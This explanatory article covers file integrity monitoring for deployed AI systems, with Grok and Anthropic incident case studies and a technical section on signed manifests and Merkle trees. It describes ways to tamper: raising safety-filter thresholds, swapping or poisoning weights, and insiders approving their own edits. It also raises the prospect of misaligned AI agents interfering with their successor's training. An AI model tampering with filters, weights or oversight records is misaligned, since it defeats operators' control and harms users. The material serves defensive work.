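# Detecting unauthorised changes to deployed AI models, serving code and safety filters with baselines and allowlists

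## What counts as tampering with a deployed AI system, and how can tracking changes reveal it?

An AI service such as a chatbot or a coding assistant depends on files that store the learned numbers that make up the model, the software that runs it, and the instructions and filters its operator has added. Anyone who can alter those files can alter the answers users get. To detect such changes, an operator can record what the files should look like and later check them against that record. Security engineers call this file integrity monitoring, which MITRE's *File Integrity Monitoring*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, defines as comparing current files with an earlier snapshot and raising an alert when a file has been added, changed or removed.

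Operators also change their own systems constantly, for good reasons, and a comparison with the baseline alone would flag every update. So they keep a list of the changes they have approved and investigate only the differences that are not on it.

### The parts of a deployed system

Here, a deployed system means everything that shapes the answers users get. It has five main parts, and changing any one of them can change the answers.

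The model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. An attacker who replaces them replaces the model, even if the service's name and web page stay the same. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from hidden modification, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. A swapped coding model might write sound code for nearly everyone but insert weaknesses only for one government's contractors.

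Serving code is the software that loads a model, passes requests to it and returns its answers. Faults in this code affect users even when the model's weights are correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the service behind the company's Claude models. One misconfiguration in August 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A separate routing error sent some short requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic across machines, that share reached 16% in the worst hour.

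Settings are the values that software reads when it starts or runs. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" of its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

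The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction telling its coding tool to be less verbose. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction made the tool worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Prompts are also easy to tamper with. In 2025 someone edited the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without approval.

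The last part is the safety filter, a classifier or rule outside the main model that blocks, flags or reroutes requests or answers. Suppose a classifier scores each answer for danger from 0 to 1, and the system blocks everything above 0.5. If somebody raises that threshold to 0.9, answers that score between 0.5 and 0.9 now get through. The model hasn't changed, and a user asking ordinary questions would notice nothing.

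Anthropic's own staff made the changes to Claude and Claude Code described above, so none of those was tampering. The edit to Grok's prompt, however, lacked xAI's approval. An unauthorised change is one made without the approval that the operator's own rules require, whatever its effect, and tampering is an unauthorised change made deliberately. Comparing files cannot show intent, so an operator has to treat a careless engineer's edit and an intruder's edit alike until a person has investigated.

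Google's *Risks*, part of the company's security framework for AI, defines tampering differently. It separates "model source tampering", which affects a model's code, its weights and the outside software it depends on, from "model deployment tampering", which affects the components that serve the model. Its example of source tampering is an attack on PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, in which a nightly build pulled in a malicious dependency. For deployment tampering, it cites researchers who found that models on the hosting site Hugging Face shared infrastructure, so a malicious model could tamper with the others.

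Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as AI systems' freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". This is narrower than the definition of an unauthorised change because it leaves out harmless edits. However, it also covers hidden changes by people formally entitled to make them, and Banerjee and Aarne apply it to training data and training infrastructure as well as the finished system. For monitoring, testing for approval is more practical, because a program can check whether an approval exists but cannot easily check whether a modification "could compromise" outputs or behaviour.

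### The records, and the loop that uses them

The method uses cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A hash function takes a file of any size, from one line of settings to hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and produces a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If any bit of the file changes, the hash changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

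A manifest lists the parts of a release with the hash of each. A hash alone does not show who approved a file, and an intruder who can change both the file and the manifest can replace the old hash with one that matches the altered file. A digital signature on the manifest, made with a secret key, shows who approved it and that it has not changed since. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered manifest.

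The baseline is the stored record of a state that the operator has approved, often a signed manifest. The allowlist holds the changes or states that the operator has approved in advance, so that they raise no alarm. The check then runs in a loop:

1. **Record.** When the operator approves a release, a program computes the hash of every part, and the people responsible sign the resulting manifest. This becomes the baseline.
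2. **Measure.** Later, every night or each time a server starts, a program computes the hashes again from what is on the server at that moment.
3. **Compare.** The program matches the new hashes against the baseline and lists each part that differs, is missing or is new.
4. **Look up.** For each difference, the program searches the allowlist for an entry that covers it.
5. **Accept or raise an alarm.** If an entry covers the difference, the operator accepts the change and replaces the old baseline with the current state, a step known as rebaselining. If none does, the program alerts a person and the old baseline stays in force.

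Suppose a nightly check finds new hashes for the system prompt and the filter's settings. The prompt passes because its new hash was added to the allowlist on Tuesday. The filter's new hash isn't on the list, so the check alerts someone. That person can tell from the hash only that the settings file has changed, and needs a saved copy of the approved file to see that a threshold has moved from 0.5 to 0.9. Copies of prompts and settings take up almost no storage, but copies of weights take up a lot.

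How reliably tracking changes reveals tampering depends on how specific the allowlist is. An entry that names one file and one hash allows only that exact change, while an entry that allows any prompt edit from a certain account also allows edits by someone who has stolen the account.

### Where the method comes from

The best-known early form of this loop is Tripwire, a program for Unix computers that Gene Kim, an undergraduate at Purdue University, and his professor, Eugene Spafford, released on 2 November 1992. Spafford (2022), in *Tripwire*, traced the program to a series of break-ins in early 1991, in which intruders altered system files without changing the files' dates or simple checksums. Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Writing, Supporting, and Evaluating Tripwire*, recall that Kim asked for a research project that autumn, a few hours after Spafford had been thinking about how to tell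 which files an intruder had changed.

Careful administrators of the time kept checklists of each file's size, date and checksum. In *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire*, Kim and Spafford explain that these were weak evidence because an intruder with administrator rights can reset a file's date and rewrite the checklist. A checksum is only slightly harder to fake than a date, because engineers designed checksums to catch accidental errors, such as garbled transmissions, and a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values.

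Someone who searches blindly for a second file with the same *n*-bit fingerprint needs about 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> attempts on average, according to *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993). That is about 33,000 attempts for 16 bits, 2.1 billion for 32 bits and 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> for 128 bits, the length of the cryptographic hashes of the day. Kim and Spafford put the time to find a match to the Unix login program at under a second for a 16-bit checksum and four hours for a 32-bit one. In the design paper an ordinary workstation was enough for both, but in their plainer account the same speeds required a massively parallel computer. Among 254,686 real files, they counted 24,375 accidental collisions with a 16-bit checksum, five with a 32-bit one and none with any of three 128-bit hashes. They also used 130 workstations to search for a match to one of those hashes,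 and had found none after several weeks and 17 million attempts.

Even a long hash can be insecure if the hash function has a flaw, because an attacker can exploit the flaw instead of searching blindly. By default, Tripwire stored two hashes from unrelated designs, MD5 and Snefru, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to defeat the check. This caution was justified, because researchers have since learned to produce pairs of files with the same MD5 hash in under a minute on a laptop.

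An intruder who can edit the stored hashes can hide changes to the files, so Kim and Spafford gave as much thought to protecting the database as to the hashes. They advised administrators to create it on a machine disconnected from any network, then move it and the Tripwire program to read-only media. Tripwire called no outside utilities, since an intruder might have replaced them. It also read its instructions about what to ignore from the protected database instead of the live machine's configuration file, which an intruder could have edited to make Tripwire ignore more.

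*Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) argued that no administrator would read the reports of a checker that printed three hundred lines a day for each machine. Tripwire therefore gave each file a "selection mask", an early kind of allowlist that named the attributes that could change without a report. A log file could grow, for instance, but a change in its owner would still be reported. Kim and Spafford at first wanted no convenient way to update the baseline, since an intruder might use it. Their testers, whose files changed a little all the time, found this a serious shortcoming, so Tripwire gained an update mode that asked about each change in turn. Kim and Spafford still warned against automating updates too far, because reviewing an update matters as much as reading an alarm.

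By early 1994, users had reported at least seven cases in which Tripwire alerted administrators to intruders. Dozens more reports came from sites that used it to police their own administrators, some of whom had been making unannounced changes, and one report was about a failing disk. Users chose what to report, and there is no count of the intrusions that Tripwire missed. Still, the proportions suggest that most of what a change monitor detects is the work of colleagues.

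### Who might tamper

The Tripwire paper focuses on outside intruders but also mentions authorised users who break local rules. Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker for AI systems: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or from selling stolen weights.

They consider nation-states the most likely attackers, with the money and skill to get into well-defended networks. Such an intruder often uses an employee's stolen password, so the intrusion looks like that employee's work in the logs. They think terrorist groups would mostly be limited to cruder methods, such as planting bad text in public data, which happens before there is a deployed system to monitor.

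Insiders are harder to catch by tracking changes, because some of them control the records this method relies on. An engineer who can both change a filter and add the change to the allowlist can tamper without triggering an alert. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. They propose requiring several people to authorise a deployment and having someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorised one.

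A misaligned AI agent is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly that such an agent would interfere with the training of its successor. They judged that the models of the time probably lacked the ability to do this, but expected that to change soon. Finding an opportunity would be less of an obstacle, since AI companies already use their models to write code. Monitoring should treat an agent with permission to edit serving code or filter settings like any other insider, who should not be able to approve their own changes or write to the baseline.

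### Three separate questions

People who hear that a system has "passed its integrity check" may take this to mean that it is safe. The check answers two narrower questions, whether anything has changed and whether someone approved the change. Whether the result is any good is a third question, and the answers can come apart:

| Case | Changed since the baseline? | Approved? | Good result? | Alarm? |
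|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's instruction to be less verbose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An engineer fixes a crash at night without sign-off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder swaps the weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The operator releases a model that someone poisoned in training | No | Yes | No | No |

The engineer's repair was good, but the alarm over it is correct because the operator's rules required a sign-off and nobody gave one. It would also be correct for Anthropic's instruction to raise no alarm. Only tests of behaviour could have caught the problem with that instruction, and the company's tests missed it. InfoQ (2026) reported that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes, and that many staff were using different builds from the public's. Anthropic responded by testing each prompt change more broadly and releasing it more gradually.

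Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route of attack on AI integrity, and point out that it may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Poisoning is more troubling than a model swap because, if an operator takes a baseline of a poisoned model, the poisoned weights become the approved ones and the hashes will keep matching. Banerjee and Aarne prefer hash checks as a defence against a model swap, where a clean original exists to compare with. For poisoning, they propose auditing the training data, examining the model itself and monitoring its behaviour in use. Behaviour can also change after approval while every stored file still matches, for example when the altered code exists only in a server's memory.

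## What has happened when deployed AI systems were changed without approval?

The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. By xAI's own account, somebody changed Grok's system prompt without approval in February 2025 and again in May. Grok's worst failure, that July, came from what looks like an ordinary software update. At Anthropic, approved changes made that summer degraded some Claude models for weeks. (Grok's maker now goes by another name, and Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* uses the new one.)

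### February 2025: an instruction to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 contained an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the prompt, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Walls could see the prompt because xAI did not try to hide it. Programmer Simon Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a since-deleted post in which xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

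The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported on 23 February that Babuschkin had confirmed the change and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. He said an employee had made it "because they thought it would help", that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved.

It is less clear that the edit was unauthorised. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported it as an unapproved change by a rogue employee. But eWeek reported Babuschkin as saying both that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and that code reviewers had missed the change, and these statements don't fit together easily. The edit lacked approval if no reviewer saw it. But if a reviewer let it through in a batch of other changes,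 xAI's own process approved it, and "unapproved" means only that senior people disliked it afterwards.

Grok's replies to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further training. The cause may have been more innocent, since a chatbot's answers vary and so do the web pages it searches. Outsiders could read only the prompt, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

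### May 2025: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The account began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The same day, *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler became the first to document the behaviour. CNBC also reproduced it.

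xAI published an explanation on the evening of 15 May, less than two days after the edit. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, the company wrote in a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, and whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name the person, publish the inserted text or explain how the edit got past review.

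A version of the text did circulate, because users asked Grok for it. In that version, Grok was to accept the claim as real and reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. *Make The Prompt Public*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quoted it but warned that Grok might have made it up. The article also mentioned a suggestion that the instruction had reached the model through a connected tool rather than the prompt.

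xAI gave a start time for the incident but no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* put the outburst at several hours. The effects may have lasted longer. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that answer to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*.

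The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Only the checks could prevent an unreviewed edit, but the other two measures help people notice one sooner.

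### The published prompts since then

If an operator publishes its prompt, anyone can save a copy and compare later versions with it. The AI Futures Project argued that a rogue employee then couldn't add an instruction without everyone knowing. This works only if the published prompt is the one in use.

Within two months, the published record of prompts was incomplete. In July xAI blamed a new failure on several lines of instructions, and Willison found that at least one of them was missing from the history of the published prompts. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended that the GitHub copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI kept posting for a while. A few days later, Willison (2025) quoted the company as saying it had adjusted Grok's prompts again and shared the details on GitHub.

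The published copy of xAI's prompts now appears to be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists the copy's last update as December 2025. xAI may have made no edits in those six months, but that seems unlikely given how often Anthropic updates the prompts it publishes for its Claude apps. The institute counted 25 such updates across 13 models since August 2024, slightly more than one a month.

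Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and xAI disclose any system prompts for their deployed models, so there are no published prompts to compare for the other seven. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and do not apply to customers who use the model through the API.

An unreviewed edit to a system prompt can also weaken a safety measure. xAI's framework dated 30 December 2025 lists system prompts, safety training and filters among the company's safeguards against malicious use (xAI, 2025).

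### July 2025: old instructions in a new update

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok account on X. The update unexpectedly restored discarded instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

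xAI's staff noticed the answers on the morning of 8 July. They found the responsible lines by experiment, taking out parts of the instructions to see what changed. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

In May xAI had called the change "an unauthorized modification". Its July statement, as Engadget quoted it, referred only to "an update". Most likely, xAI released the code in the normal way and nobody realised what it would bring with it, which would make the July change an approved one with a terrible result. xAI did not say who had reviewed the update or whether the reviewers could see the old instructions.

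Musk gave a different explanation from his company's. xAI said that the cause was independent of the language model underneath Grok (The Hill, *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). On 12 July, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Both accounts could be partly right, since a model with different training might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. Comparing the deployed system with an approved baseline can find a fault in newly changed code and instructions, where xAI located it, but would miss one in the weights, where Musk located it, because the company had already approved those weights and their hashes would have matched.

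In mid-July, xAI reported a related fault that occurred without any change to its files. When users asked for Grok's surname, it searched the web, found a meme about its earlier outburst and answered "MechaHitler".

### August and September 2025: approved changes at Anthropic

The routing error at Anthropic, which sent short requests to servers configured for long ones, began on 5 August 2025. The company deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Few requests were misrouted on other companies' clouds, with the share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

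The misconfiguration that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers went live on 25 August, and Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. A third fault began on 25 or 26 August (the company gives both dates), when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each next word. Engineers had removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Without the workaround, the system sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Anthropic undid the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

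Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. In its 9 September notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

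### Would a comparison have raised an alarm?

Suppose each operator had compared its prompts, settings and serving code with a baseline every hour, and had allowlisted only reviewed changes.

| Change | Approved? | Time until reversal or fix | Result of an hourly comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | Alarm within an hour, unless a reviewer had passed the edit |
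| Grok's prompt, 14 May 2025 | No | Several hours, perhaps more than a day | Alarm by about 4:15 a.m. |
| Grok's upstream code, 7 July 2025 | Apparently | 16 hours | Change found and accepted |
| Anthropic's routing error, 5 August 2025 | Yes | 30 days | Change found and accepted |

This method is best suited to changes like the May edit, but the timing of the checks matters a great deal. A nightly check at 2 a.m. would have run 75 minutes before the edit, and the next would have found it almost 23 hours after it was made, long after a newspaper reporter did. An alarm at 4:15 a.m. also achieves little unless someone authorised to restore the old prompt is awake, which is a good argument for xAI's round-the-clock team.

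All this assumes that whoever bypassed review in May could not also change the allowlist. xAI has not explained how the bypass happened, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the assumption holds.

In July, a comparison of stored code would have detected the update but treated it as an approved release. A better check would have compared the fully assembled instructions with the approved version just before the software passed them to the model. This would have exposed the old lines at the first request, so xAI's staff would not have needed experiments to find them.

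Anthropic had approved its changes, so a check for unauthorised changes should not have raised an alarm. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a routine change made the routing error much worse. Staff did not connect the two at first, and Anthropic wrote that it had lacked a clear way to link complaints to recent changes. A dated record of accepted changes would have narrowed the search, though perhaps not by much, because the company changes its systems all the time.

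In these cases the approved changes did at least as much harm as the unapproved ones, and Anthropic's lasted far longer. Another long-lasting approved change came in 2026, when Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its decision to lower Claude Code's reasoning effort. One reason Anthropic's changes lasted longer is that the unapproved May edit produced absurd answers to simple questions, while Anthropic's faults looked like ordinary variation in the model's output. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would try to cause faults that look ordinary.

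### Why so few cases are public

Grok appears so often on this list partly because it answers in public. Anyone on X could see its replies in May, and reporters could collect them. Most chatbots answer in private, which xAI itself says makes third-party reports less useful. We therefore can't conclude from this list that xAI controls its prompts worse than companies whose prompts and answers nobody else can see.

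The edits were also easy to spot. The May edit forced a single topic into every conversation. The February edit was subtler because it made Grok leave something out, and people discovered it when a user obtained the prompt. If xAI had hidden the prompt, people might have noticed only that Grok had become less critical of Musk.

Operators rarely have to disclose unauthorised changes. California and New York require AI developers to report certain safety incidents, but according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, an unauthorised modification of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither edit to Grok's prompt would have qualified. The public mostly learns of a change when users notice its effects and the company decides to explain.

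Outsiders have only the company's word on whether anyone approved a change. A company with an embarrassing chatbot has a reason to blame a rogue employee, and many people doubted xAI's explanation in May. VentureBeat wrote that the edit could have been a political stunt, an employee's protest or a failed experiment. A signed record of who approved each change would settle whether an edit was authorised, if the company let an independent auditor read it.

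These cases show that unapproved changes reach the public, even at a large company with a review process. They don't show how often this happens, because undetected tampering leaves no record, so the number of known cases is only a minimum. They also don't show that prompts are the usual target. None of the cases here involved swapped weights, a malicious update through a trusted release channel, or the kind of tampering with a server's memory that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories. Such attacks on deployed AI systems may be rare, or the victims may not have noticed them, since a careful attacker would leave the answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

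## How is a baseline of model weights made, stored and checked?

A person can find a line added to a prompt by reading it, but nobody can find a change to 70 billion weights that way. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights". Mihai Maruseac, who leads work on AI at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that people discover a malicious model only when they run it. An operator who wants to know whether weights have changed therefore has to compare their hashes with a baseline, and the result is reliable only if the baseline is.

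### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

A large model is stored as a folder of files. The weights take up most of the space and are usually split over several files. The folder also contains a configuration file, which describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on. The hosting site Hugging Face recommends weight files of about 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). At the recommended size, a 140 GB model has seven weight files.

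*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a hash for each file and one signature over the complete list. A mismatch then shows which file has changed, and a one-line change to the configuration does not require hashing all 140 GB again, as it would if the whole folder were hashed as one stream. Signing the complete list also means that the check fails if someone combines the weights of one release with the configuration of another. If each file were signed separately, every signature in that mix would still be valid. The operator keeps the signed list somewhere that people who can write to the weights cannot reach.

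To check a server, a program first verifies the signature on the manifest and confirms that it comes from the expected signer. The second half of that step matters, since an intruder can make a perfectly valid signature with a key of their own. The program then computes the hash of each file on the disk and compares it with the list. In this invented example, the check fails for three reasons:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash computed today | Result |
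|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 9f2c… | 9f2c… | Match |
| weights-2 | 41d8… | c07a… | Altered |
| configuration | e3b1… | e3b1… | Match |
| tokenizer | 77a0… | none | Missing |
| weights-8 | none | 5d19… | Added |

*BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that have a built-in memory component, tested a check of this kind on a full production model. The attack changed six tensors (blocks of weights) that connect the memory to the rest of the model. The check accepted the signed original, rejected the altered copy and identified exactly those six tensors. A check of only the memory's large table would have passed, because the attack did not change that table. An operator who lists only the biggest or most obviously sensitive files could miss a change in the same way.

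CoSAI advises checking a model right after downloading it and again just before the software loads it from disk into memory. The longer the gap between checking and loading, the more time an intruder has to change a file that has already passed.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The most widely backed format for such manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer set it out in June 2025, two months after the first stable release of the software that implements it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature file as containing a list of all the files in a release with the hash of each, optional notes, and a digital signature over the whole list. The release can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is a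 separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without repackaging it.

That file has three layers. The innermost layer is the list of file names and hashes. The middle layer is an envelope that joins the list to its signature, so nobody has to keep track of two files. The outer layer adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

Red Hat's engineers demonstrated the format on a two-billion-parameter model from IBM. They signed the folder and verified it successfully, then deleted the configuration file and verified the folder again. The second check failed with the message "Signature mismatch", which didn't include the missing file's name, so someone would still have had to compare the lists to identify it.

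The signature covers only files in the model's folder, and sometimes not all of them. *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, states that the signing software by default skips the bookkeeping files of Git, a version-control program. Users can name further paths to skip, and IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives customers a command that skips two. Skipping those two is harmless, but the check won't detect changes to any skipped file, so an operator should keep the list of skipped paths short and protect it as carefully as the manifest. System prompts, serving code and filters are usually stored outside the model's folder, and the signature does not cover them unless the operator adds them. Maruseac says adding them would take little work, because the software treats a model as a collection of files.

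Several publishers had adopted model signing by 2026. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and its *Model Signature Verification* page shows customers how to verify a 70-billion-parameter model. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face but does not name a format. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle began with a prototype that automatically signs a model under the uploader's identity during upload, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). By July 2026, Maruseac was describing a system in which Kaggle's upload software generates the signatures and its servers verify them.

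Fewer people check model signatures than make them. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that signing tools leave it to users to enforce verification when they deploy a model. It introduces an add-on that enforces verification automatically on clusters of servers, but Red Hat's version was still a technology preview in August 2026, according to Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026). The abstract of a June conference talk, DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), says that operators routinely sign and verify packaged software, but almost never AI models. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar software will one day stop a model from loading if its signature fails verification.

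### Merkle trees

A standard hash function such as SHA-256 works through a file in order, combining each block with the result from the block before. This makes it hard to split the work among processors, and a program has to read the whole file again to check any part of it.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. Building one involves cutting the data into pieces, hashing each piece separately, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. If any piece changes, so does the root. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain this construction in *Sentry*, a system for verifying models and datasets.

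Take a file of four pieces, A, B, C and D, with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The program hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, hashes *c* and *d* together to get *f*, and hashes *e* and *f* together to get the root, which the operator signs. To check piece C later, the program:

1. reads C and computes *c*;
2. takes *d* from the stored tree and computes *f* from *c* and *d*;
3. takes *e* from the stored tree and computes the root from *e* and *f*;
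4. compares this root with the signed one.

It needed two stored hashes, *d* and *e*, and did not have to read A, B or D. These stored hashes are called siblings. Only the root has to be protected, because if an intruder alters a sibling, the computed root no longer matches.

Each doubling of the number of pieces adds only one level to the tree and one sibling hash to each check, so the method scales well. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Dividing it into pieces of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes) gives about 133,500 pieces. Seventeen levels of pairing cover at most 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072 pieces, so the tree needs 18. Checking one piece against the root then takes 18 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes. When the operator legitimately replaces a piece, the program needs to recompute only that piece's hash and the 18 above it.

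Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, uses a Merkle tree to check weights every time a server reads them from disk. It divides the weights into 4 KB blocks and relies on a Linux feature that Android phones have used since 2013 to protect their system software. Whenever the serving code requests a block, Linux hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result is wrong, Linux returns an error instead of the block. The serving code needs no changes, and there is no interval between checking a block and reading it.

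The overhead is modest. The stored hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the model, or 1.1 GB for our 140 GB example. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but a server typically does this only when it starts. Tinfoil needed just over four minutes to package and hash a 183 GB model, and about thirteen and a half minutes for a 554 GB model. The check no longer applies once the weights are in the graphics chips' memory, because Linux is no longer reading them from disk.

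### The cost of a full check, and the trouble with spot checks

Hashing all 133,500 pieces takes 431 seconds, or just over seven minutes, at the speed of about 310 MiB per second that Dhekne measured in *Modelstamp* (2026). This agrees with *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), which gives several minutes for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor and tens of minutes for a model approaching 1 TB. Each piece or file has its own hash, so the work is easy to split across processor cores. Eight cores could finish our example in under a minute if the disk supplied 2.6 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi hash on the graphics chip itself.

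Seven minutes hardly matters for a nightly check of one server. It is more of a nuisance when an operator is starting hundreds of servers to meet a surge in demand, and the operator may be tempted to check only a random sample.

Suppose each pass checks a random 1% of the pieces, which takes 4.3 seconds, and an intruder has altered just one piece. A pass then has a 1% chance of finding the change. The chance of having found it after *n* independent passes is

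1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

which reaches 50% only at *n* = 69 and 95% at *n* = 299. With one pass a night, the operator would wait more than two months for even odds and almost ten months for 95%. Sampling doesn't even save much work. Sixty-nine passes take about five minutes of hashing in total, and two more minutes would have bought a full check and certainty. Reaching 95% takes 21 minutes of hashing, three times as long as checking everything once.

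At two bytes per parameter, one piece contains 524,288 weights, so it is not a trivial target. The attack in *BadEngram* shows that a harmful edit can be confined to a few tensors.

Spot checks do much better against large changes. If an intruder alters 69 pieces scattered through the model, a single pass has a 50% chance of finding at least one, and with 460 altered pieces the chance is 99%. A swap for a separately trained model changes practically every piece, so the first piece checked would reveal it. An operator who worries only about swaps could reasonably use spot checks, but there seems to be little reason to ignore other changes.

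If a full check is too slow, the operator can shuffle the pieces and work through them without repeats, 1% at a time. This takes as much work per pass as random sampling, and it finds a single lasting change after about 50 passes on average and 100 at most. The order should be secret and change after every cycle, or an intruder could predict which pieces were safe to alter for a while. For most servers, I would still choose a full check at each start, because the server has to read all the weights then anyway.

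### Copies that no longer match the original

Operators often serve a converted copy of a model instead of the files that came out of training. Quantising a model stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, our 140 GB example shrinks to about 35 GB. Sharding splits the weights differently across files or chips without changing their values. Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes the values.

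All three produce files with new hashes, and comparing hashes does not show how much has changed. A faithful 4-bit copy, a copy with one malicious edit and an entirely different model all register as a mismatch.

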